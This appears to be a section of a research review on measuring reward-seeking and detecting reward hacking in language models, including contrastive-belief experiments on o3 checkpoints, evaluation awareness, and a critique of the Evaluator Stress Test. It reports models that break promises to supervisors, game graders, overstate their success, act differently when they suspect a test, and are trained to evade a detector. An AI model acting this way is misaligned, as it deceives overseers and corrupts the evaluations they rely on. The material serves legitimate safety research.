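Redwood had also noticed that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than one particular trick. However, reward hacking does not always involve reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, gives the example of a model that habitually marks difficult tests as "skip" without thinking about how anyone will score it.

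### Reward-seeking during the training of o3

Højmark and colleagues then examined four checkpoints, or saved versions, of o3 from a training run that was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They tested these on 14 sets of programming tasks, ten of which had an ethical or safety theme, such as whether to falsify a compliance report.

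On average, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the three other authorities grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, with estimated probabilities of nearly 1. The gaps between pairs without the grader changed much less, so the later model was not simply more obedient to any authority it had read about. The growth was clear on the short exercises, but on a set of tasks built around ethical dilemmas, the estimated probability that the grader's gap over users had grown was only 17%.

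In the honesty test, the programming task required a tool that the model could use only with administrator rights. To get those rights, it had to promise a supervisor never to use the tool. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
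| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Learning from the documents that the grader rewards completion did little to change how often the late checkpoint broke its promise, while learning that the grader rewards honesty almost stopped the behaviour. We would expect this if the model already assumed that its grader rewarded finished tasks. Both versions of the early checkpoint broke fewer promises than before, perhaps because reading so many documents about honesty had drawn its attention to honesty. In a second task, which put the model under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, the gap between the two versions was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

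One rival explanation is that later checkpoints are better at recalling the implanted beliefs. On the ten themed sets of tasks, the early checkpoint mentioned these beliefs in about 1% of its longest chains of reasoning, and the late checkpoint in about 11%. Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the answers whose reasoning recalled the beliefs correctly. The gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each opposing authority. But the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of the ten themed sets, so this check relies on few examples.

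Alternatively, a model with more programming experience may associate code with graders more strongly than with users or executives. Højmark and colleagues propose testing this directly by setting the grader against an authority just as closely tied to code, such as Python's official style guide, but they have not run the experiment.

### Weak points in the measurement

The contrast works best if the model has both preferences in mind. The o3 checkpoints remembered both well when Højmark and colleagues asked them directly, but while programming they almost never mentioned any authority's preference except the grader's. A model that thinks only of the grader's preference may not notice a conflict, and might even assume that users agree with the grader. In one published transcript, o3 recalled that the leadership demanded honesty and broke its promise anyway. But Højmark and colleagues picked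 the published transcripts by hand, so we can't tell from them how often the model knowingly sided with the grader.

Poor recall can result from a motive. The model trained to please the leadership correctly stated the preference of EU law only 27% of the time when the leadership preferred the opposite. After fine-tuning on the documents about EU law alone, it was right every time. In some of its wrong answers, it recalled both preferences and then gave the leadership's to please them.

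The documents may also favour one authority by accident. Højmark and colleagues matched their number, length and structure, but a memo about a grader may still be more believable than one in which executives insist on double quotes. Such a bias could distort any single gap, but it matters less when comparing checkpoints given the same documents, unless training changes how believable the documents seem. When asked to rate the documents for realism, the late checkpoint gave slightly lower scores for every authority, with no sign of a growing bias towards the grader.

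Each reported rate comes from one fine-tuned copy. In an earlier version of the experiment, five repeats of one setting gave final rates between 82% and 86%, but the repeats shared most of their documents, so the true variation is probably larger. Fine-tuning may also have changed the models in ways that nobody checked.

Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method many times before the test worked reliably, so a tester who finds no gap in a new model cannot easily tell whether the model is indifferent to graders or the documents failed to change its beliefs. A positive gap applies only to the kind of task tested, because a model may think about graders when it writes code and about users' satisfaction when it chats.

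### Habits, pursuit and ultimate aims

The online essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, published shortly after the study, distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". A reflex is a habit that was rewarded in training and continues where it is no longer rewarded. The essay's example is Claude Opus, which tends to make its work look more successful than it is. It readily accepts that a user dislikes this but keeps doing it. A model trying to please the user, or even to please a gullible judge of the user's satisfaction, would stop.

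One of the study's co-authors cited the contrastive results in reply. The essay's author said they already accepted that models adapt to what they believe graders want, and were arguing about how much this varies with context.

The two positions are compatible, and changing a model's beliefs can help tell the two kinds of behaviour apart. A reflex should appear equally in both copies, while a model that pursues reward should change its behaviour to match what it believes is rewarded. The existing results come mostly from short programming tasks, which resemble the settings where models receive rewards in training. Nobody has yet reported the same comparison on ordinary user requests, where the essay's author mostly sees reflexes.

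The test also does not show why a model wants the grader's approval. A terminal reward-seeker values approval for its own sake, while an instrumental one uses it to protect another goal, for example by avoiding retraining that would change that goal. Both follow the grader while it has power over them, so both produce the same gap. They may behave differently when the grader can no longer affect anything the model cares about, because the instrumental reward-seeker then has no reason to satisfy it.

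Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes other motives close to reward-seeking. An AI might want each of its actions to be reinforced, or it might want to be deployed, regardless of its reward. An AI that wanted to be deployed would also side with the grader if it expected high scores to lead to deployment. Documents that separate the grader's verdict from the decision to deploy could help distinguish these motives, but Højmark and colleagues did not try this.

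### Models that recognise a grader test

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would take much less work. Højmark and colleagues also tried this, and the method correctly identified the favoured authority when they told a model which one to serve. Without such instructions, both the early and the late o3 checkpoints sided with the grader, but the gaps between the grader and the other authorities did not consistently grow with training. When the conflict appeared in the user's message, the gap between grader and users rose from 56 points at the early checkpoint to 69 at the late one, while the gap between grader and leadership stayed at about 50. When the conflict appeared in system or developer instructions, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps.

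GPT-5.5, a later model with safety training, favoured the grader by 40 points over users and by 19 over the leadership when the conflict was in the user's message. When Højmark and colleagues then added a one-line tag naming the task "subtle_bug", which tends to make models reason about what a task is really testing, the gaps fell to −5 and −9.

Some models wrote that they had recognised a test. GPT-5.5 once wondered whether the stated preference was a trap to see if it would choose the grade over OpenAI. The late o3 checkpoint once noted that single quotes would lose it marks, suspected the test was about loyalty to the leadership, and used single quotes. If a model goes against the stated grader because it thinks the real grader will reward it for doing so, it is still seeking reward, but the test counts it as not seeking reward. Such clear cases were rare in o3 and more common in GPT-5.5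 when the conflict was in the user's message. Usually, the reasoning went back and forth for so long that nobody could tell which thought had decided the answer.

Implanting the belief through documents removes the suspicious statement from the prompt. Højmark and colleagues searched about 80,000 answers from fine-tuned models for signs that a model thought someone had planted its beliefs to test it. They found one such answer, in which the model briefly considered whether the grading rules were a "red herring". The search could not detect doubts that did not appear in the answers. In the discussion under their post about the study, one of the researchers expected that fake documents might stop working on more capable models, which will more easily detect that the claims conflict with their other knowledge.

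### Awareness of a test and its effect on behaviour

A model can recognise a test without acting differently because of it. For example, a delivery robot may recognise the inspector and still take every parcel to the right door. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. A model can reason this way and still ignore what the grader rewards.

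The distinction matters for the contrastive test because both copies face the same tasks with the same signs of a test. If a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, both copies do so, and the effect largely cancels out. Awareness becomes a problem when the model realises that its belief about the grader is false, or uses that belief to guess what the tester hopes to see.

How often a model mentions a test is also a poor guide to what it has registered internally. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that each of six open models had a direction in its internal activity that separates test questions from ordinary conversations. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to questions from an honesty benchmark contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and at most 0.2% showed it adapting its answer to a test. The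 strength of the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19. Artificially strengthening the signal in four of the models did make such mentions more common. The test questions and conversations differed in style and subject, so the signal may partly reflect those differences.

To find out whether evaluation awareness affects behaviour, researchers have to vary a model's awareness while keeping the task the same. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that signs of awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late checkpoint of the o3 run. He also described experiments in which covert harmful behaviour became more common when awareness was removed and rarer when it was added, so awareness made the model look safer than it was.

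Anthropic found a weaker effect in Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to passages from the models' system card that a reader quoted under the post by Højmark and colleagues. Suppressing the models' internal representation of a grader lowered their reward in training environments, so the representation affected their behaviour. But suppressing it mostly changed style and presentation, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in misaligned behaviour.

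## Perturbing the evaluator to detect proxy exploitation

A model can exploit a flaw in its evaluator without believing anything about the evaluator. If bullet points earned high scores in training, the model may keep using them regardless of any later information about graders. To test for this habit, a tester can change the answers that the evaluator scores, without changing the model.

Suppose the delivery robot writes a report after each shift, and a language model judge scores it out of 10. The report deserves 6 points for its content, but the judge adds 2 for bullet points, so it gets 8. Multiplying every score by ten would not reveal this, because a quarter of the score would still come from the bullet points, just as the parcel-scanning robot always compared 12k with 10k, whatever the value of k. But if the engineer turns the bullet points into ordinary paragraphs and keeps every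 sentence, the score falls to 6, which shows that the judge was adding 2 points for layout.

In a simulator, a tester can change a physical detail that the task does not depend on. Suppose a simulated robot reaches the door early by wedging a wheel into a wall, where a bug in the collision code throws it forward. A slight change in friction may stop this exploit from working but should have little effect on ordinary driving. A robot that doesn't use the exploit may also fail after the change if it was trained at a single friction value, so the tester should try the same change on a robot that she knows drives normally.

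### The Evaluator Stress Test

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) turned this idea into a method for monitoring training. Its Evaluator Stress Test rewrites each answer in two ways, and the judge scores five rewrites of each kind. Format perturbations change the layout, for example by removing headers, but keep the length within 5% of the original. Content perturbations paraphrase the answer or extract its key information, but keep the layout.

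Write J(y) for the judge's score of answer y, and T(y) for a rewritten version. The two sensitivities are the average losses of score:

$$\Delta_{\text{fmt}} = \mathbb{E}\left[J(y) - J(T_{\text{fmt}}(y))\right] \qquad \Delta_{\text{cnt}} = \mathbb{E}\left[J(y) - J(T_{\text{cnt}}(y))\right]$$

The test combines them into one statistic, with a tiny constant ε to avoid division by zero:

$$G(y) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}} + \Delta_{\text{cnt}} + \varepsilon}$$

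A high G should mean that the answer's score comes more from layout than from substance. Akter and colleagues flag answers with G above 0.6.

Both kinds of rewrite must keep the original meaning, which two programs check. One must rate the similarity of the two texts above 0.85, and the other must give a probability above 0.7 that each text implies the other. About 94% of format rewrites and 92% of content rewrites pass these checks. People who reviewed 100 rewrites of each kind judged about 87% to be equivalent to the original. The checks matter because the false alarm rate was 6.2% for rewrites that passed and 18.3% for format rewrites that failed.

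The complete detector adds two other signals to G. One tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores during training, and the other checks for correct answers based on invalid reasoning.

### Results on language models

Akter and colleagues trained Llama-3 models of two sizes on summarisation, instruction following, refusal of unsafe requests and long answers with citations. GPT-4 or Llama-3-70B served as the judge, and three people labelled 1,200 pairs of responses. The detector had a precision of 74.2% (the share of flagged items that were real exploitation) and a recall of 78.6% (the share of real exploitation that it flagged).

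Those figures match only one of the 32 experimental conditions, in which the smaller model learned to summarise with GPT-4 as judge. For all 1,200 items, the paper's comparison of methods gives 71.7% precision and 75.2% recall. If 17.1% of the items involved exploitation, as the paper reports, the detector caught about 154 of 205 cases and raised about 61 false alarms.

The paper is also inconsistent about the threshold. In one passage, recall is 75.2% at a threshold of 0.5 and 78.6% at 0.6. A higher threshold flags fewer items, so it can't raise recall on the same data.

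Both sets of figures describe the complete detector. Without the perturbation test, precision was 68.1% and recall 70.8%, so the test added about four points to each. Its contribution depends on the kind of exploitation, as the recall figures show:

| Kind of exploitation | Perturbation test | Correlation tracker | Complete detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on layout | 76% | 48% | 79% |
| Confident false statements | 14% | 70% | 72% |
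| Flattering agreement with the user | 12% | 67% | 71% |
| Invented citations | 18% | 71% | 75% |

Changing the layout does not expose an invented citation, because the citation raises the judge's score just as much in a plain paragraph. However, the detector does not depend on the rewrites used to develop it. With three new kinds of rewrite, such as reordering sentences, its precision fell only to 69.4%.

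The advance warning comes mainly from the correlation tracker. On summaries, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and human scores fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints, and the tracker raised an alarm at the fourth. Across conditions, alarms came a median of three checkpoints before people preferred the model's answers less than half the time. But the two alarms that the paper dates, at checkpoints 3 and 4, conflict with its published protocol, which uses the first five checkpoints only for calibration and allows no alarms during them. The paper also describes monitoring as needing no new human labels after calibration, but correlating the judge's new scores with human scores requires new human labels.

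When an alarm triggered countermeasures, such as a penalty for exploitative formatting or a random choice of judge, people preferred the model's answers 60.4% of the time, up from 52.1%. Extra computing alone raised the rate to 54.2%. There was no control run with the same countermeasures always on, so the results don't show whether the alarms themselves helped.

### Deliberate evasion

Akter and colleagues also fine-tuned models that were given a description of the test and told to keep exploiting the judge while keeping their scores stable under perturbation. The test's precision fell from 74.2% to 65.9% and its recall from 78.6% to 68.7%, while its false alarm rate rose from 5.1% to 12.3%.

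They then combined all three signals with a judge whose instructions warned it against such tricks. Precision was 78.1% and recall 74.3% while the models were trying to evade the full combination. The better judge accounts for much of that recovery. With the same kind of judge and no evasion, precision was 78.9% and recall 79.1%, so evasion still lowered recall by about five points.

### Problems with the statistic

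The paper places G between 0 and 1, but G falls outside that range whenever one sensitivity is positive and the other negative. In the paper's example of exploitation, the format sensitivity is 0.31 and the content sensitivity is −0.12, so G is 0.31/0.19, or about 1.63. The first two rows of the table are the paper's examples, and the rest are invented to show other possible results.

| Format sensitivity | Content sensitivity | G | Flagged? | What the numbers mean |
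|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.35 | No | Honest improvement, according to the paper |
| 0.31 | −0.12 | 1.63 | Yes | Exploitation, according to the paper |
| 0.31 | −0.40 | −3.44 | No | Layout matters as much as before, but paraphrasing helps more |
| −0.31 | −0.12 | 0.72 | Yes | The answer scores better with a different layout |
| 0.02 | −0.01 | 2.00 | Yes | The judge hardly reacts to either change |

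Taking the absolute values of both sensitivities would keep G in range, but would hide whether the layout helped or hurt. Akter and colleagues plot G on an axis from 0 to 1, so their program may limit the values, but the paper gives no rule for this. An engineer would do better to report the format sensitivity itself, with its margin of error.

The signs are also inconsistent. A sensitivity is defined as positive when the perturbation lowers the score. The paper reports that adding bullet points and headers raised scores by 0.23 and paraphrasing lowered them by 0.08, which makes the sensitivities −0.23 and 0.08, yet it treats these results as evidence of exploitation. Reversing both signs does not fix the statistic, since G is about 1.53 either way. More importantly, if adding headers raises an answer's score, the judge can be swayed by headers, but the original answer had not gained all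 the points available from them.

### Why a paraphrase cannot measure sensitivity to content

Akter and colleagues define content sensitivity as the change in score when the quality of the content changes and the layout stays fixed. A paraphrase that passes their checks has the same content as the original, so a good judge should give it the same score. The test therefore measures sensitivity to wording rather than content. Extracting the key information does change the content, but a strict check should reject the shortened text because it does not imply the details it leaves out.

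This reverses the meaning of some results. In the paper's honest example, the score fell by 0.15 after a rewording meant to preserve the meaning. That drop is a reason to distrust the judge, but it lowers G and makes the answer look better. A model could use this to escape detection. If it exploits the judge's bias toward both headers (0.31) and certain phrases (0.25), G is 0.55 and the test does not flag it.

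The engineer needs to measure the judge's sensitivity to content with changes that should alter the score. She could delete the sentence about a lost parcel from the robot's report, or replace a correct delivery time with a wrong one, while keeping the layout the same. A good judge would then lower the score, while one that mostly rewards layout would barely change it.

### The claimed guarantee

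The paper also offers a theorem. Let H(y) be the score that people would give, on the same scale as J. The theorem assumes that valid rewrites change H by at most δ, with high probability, and that the checks wrongly classify at most a share β of rewrites. If G exceeds a threshold τ, the claim is that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[J(y)-H(y)\right] \ge \frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\,\Delta_{\text{cnt}} - \delta - \beta \max_T \left|J(y)-J(T(y))\right|$$

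The proof first rearranges G > τ to show that the format sensitivity is greater than τ/(1 − τ) times the content sensitivity. This requires the denominator of G to be positive. The proof then splits the judge's error on the original answer, J(y) − H(y), into the format sensitivity and the judge's error on the reformatted answer, up to δ. Finally, it drops the error on the reformatted answer. This is valid only if the judge does not underrate the reformatted answer, which the theorem does not assume.

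The bound fails in a small example. People would score an answer 0.9 in any form. The judge scores it 0.7 with bullet points, 0.4 without them and 0.6 after a paraphrase. The sensitivities are therefore 0.3 to removing the bullet points and 0.1 to paraphrasing, so G is 0.75. With a threshold of 0.6 and perfect checks, the theorem implies that the judge overrates the answer by at least 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, but the judge underrates it by 0.2.

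Even where the missing condition holds, the bound is weak. The paper allows δ to be as large as 0.15. At that value and a threshold of 0.6, the right-hand side is positive only if the content sensitivity exceeds 0.1, but a judge that ignores wording should have a content sensitivity near zero.

### Reinforcement-learning figures from an older detector

The paper credits the Evaluator Stress Test with 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall on 2,156 episodes from games, simulated robots and grid worlds. Its appendix shows that those figures come from six anomaly detectors, none of which changes a physics parameter. They look for:

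- an unusual ratio of official reward to the true objective
- a falling correlation between the two
- odd patterns in the reward over time
- unusual sequences of actions
- implausible scores
- unauthorised changes to the code that computes the reward

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), a preprint by the same three researchers, reported the same figures a year earlier, including identical results for each category of exploitation. It describes the six detectors but contains no perturbation test.

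The figures therefore support anomaly detection only where the true objective is known. Performance fell most when the researchers removed either of the two detectors that compare the official reward with the true objective. Both detectors need a program that computes the intended reward, as reward distances do. The results do not show whether perturbing a simulator's physics would expose exploitation.

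### Reward models that react to irrelevant changes

Better evidence that evaluators respond to irrelevant features comes from studies of reward models, which score answers during training. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of change to a standard set of answer pairs, in which one answer is better than the other. They usually changed both answers in the same way and checked whether the model still scored the better one higher. This is fairer than comparing raw scores, because a change that makes text uglier may justify a lower score but should not reverse the order.

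In every mathematics pair in the original data, the correct response happened to put its result in a box, while the wrong response put it under a heading. In one test, Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, and a reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, apparently because the model had learned to reward the box.

They then trained a reward model with an extra penalty on the squared difference between its scores for an answer and for a paraphrase of it. This reduced the loss of accuracy after all the changes from 15.3 percentage points to 7.9 on ordinary conversations, and from 16.6 to 8.7 on harder ones. It also helped with changes that the model had never seen in training. But accuracy on the unchanged conversations fell from 93.6% to 90.5%, and accuracy on safety questions fell for both the original and the changed versions.

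Rewording the task can change an evaluator's score as much as rewording the answer. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models recordings of real robots and asked them to score progress towards a goal from 1 to 5. They kept the recording fixed and paraphrased the goal, for instance by describing the desired result instead of the action. Across paraphrases, GPT-5.1 gave the same recording both a failing score (1 or 2) and a successful one (4 or 5) in 30% of cases. The rate was 61% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 9% for a small model trained specifically to score robots.

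Their paraphrases were also more reliable than those in the Evaluator Stress Test. Three language models checked each paraphrase, and any one of them could reject it. In a sample that people also reviewed, only 1 of the 169 accepted paraphrases changed the meaning.

Models that contradicted themselves more often also tended to pick worse recordings when they had to choose the best of 20 (a correlation of 0.88 across 11 models). Training a small model with a penalty for varying its scores cut its contradictions from 20% to 6%, but the training also taught it the correct scores, so the penalty may account for only part of the drop.

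### A flaw is an opportunity

If an evaluator is sensitive to a proxy feature, a model could earn more reward by exploiting it, but training can reinforce the feature only once the model produces it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes fuzzing, which means feeding an automatic checker many odd inputs before training starts. Fuzzing finds exploitable flaws early, but it doesn't test whether the model would exploit them.

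Such checks can also miss flaws that the policy later exploits during training. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, testing and correcting a reward model's bias towards long answers before training often failed to stop the bias from affecting it. The developers therefore monitored length during training and recalibrated the reward model whenever the policy started to exploit the bias.

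In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) distinguished between whether a loophole exists and whether a model exploits it. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with other language models as judges. Some judges accepted absurd answers, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". But the small model wrote such answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses. In three training runs against the most easily fooled judge, the model did not learn to exploit the judge within 300 steps.

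Lyu and colleagues then mixed 14 such patterns into the model's earlier fine-tuning data, each in 0.3% to 4% of the examples. The model now learned to exploit the same judge in all three matching runs. The judge was equally flawed in both sets of runs, so its flaws alone did not determine whether the model learned to exploit it.

They predict which flaw a model will exploit first from what they call exposure:

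$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times q$$

Here N is the number of responses per training step, p is the share of responses that show the pattern, and q is the probability that the judge accepts it. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of responses and is accepted 60% of the time is rewarded about 6 times per step, while one that appears in 0.3% of responses and is accepted 90% of the time is rewarded about 0.7 times.

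In the main experiments, exploitation appeared in 12 runs. The first pattern to take over had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. Exposure did not predict later takeovers, because a pattern that the judge accepted more often could replace the first.

Exploitation appeared only on hard problems. With GRPO, a response that uses a trick the evaluator accepts gets a large advantage when most other responses in its group fail. This advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. The evidence comes from one small model with deliberately planted habits, so the exact numbers may not carry over. However, language models already use bullet points often without any planting, so exposure is high from the start with a judge that favours them.

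### Comparing the model over training

To test whether a model uses a flaw in the judge, the engineer can freeze the judge and apply the same perturbation to the model's answers at each checkpoint. Suppose the judge adds 2 points for bullet points, and the share of reports that use them grows from 10% to 60%. The average format sensitivity then rises from 0.2 to 1.2 points. Because the judge has not changed, the increase comes from the model. Akter and colleagues report how the judge's correlation with people changed during training, but not how the format sensitivity changed.

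The increase could still be legitimate, because readers may like bullet points too. The engineer should train a second copy from the same starting point, with a judge that sees every report with its formatting removed. If bullet points become more common only in the first copy, the original judge's flaw is the likely cause.

Changing the size of the flaw gives similar evidence. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) compares four versions of a reward with different corrections for length. The uncorrected reward favoured short answers, and training with it cut response length by 35%. With progressively stronger corrections, length changed by −4%, +13% and +34%, almost in proportion to the strength of the correction. Neither shorter nor longer answers were more correct, so the model was following the length bias that remained in the reward.

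A second training method can serve as the control. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO with a length-biased reward doubled a model's average response from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that rescaled rewards to discourage padding kept the average at 1,178 tokens and raised the model's benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8, so the model did not need the extra length to improve.

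Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, ran the comparison with a change that cannot alter the meaning. Their tasks describe trains and ask for a rule that separates eastbound from westbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A weak checker also accepts a list of the eastbound trains by name. Helff and colleagues rename every train and car and check the model's finished answer again, so a list of the old names fails while a real rule still works.

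Two copies of a model with 7 billion parameters were trained, one with the weak checker and one with the renaming checker. In the copy trained with the weak checker, the rewards under the two checks began to diverge around step 250, and the gap reached about 3.5 out of 10 points by step 500. In the other copy, the gap stayed near zero. The first copy was therefore using the flaw, and it had learned to do so from training with the weak checker.

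The same check works on finished models whose training outsiders cannot inspect. On 1,000 tasks, GPT-4o never passed by listing names, GPT-5 did so 4 times, and GPT-5 nano did so 368 times. GPT-5 mini never did so at low reasoning effort, but did so 32 times at medium effort and more than 80 times at high effort. These counts show that a model's answers exploit the checker, but not whether the model was aiming to satisfy the checker or had failed to find a rule and fallen back on a list.
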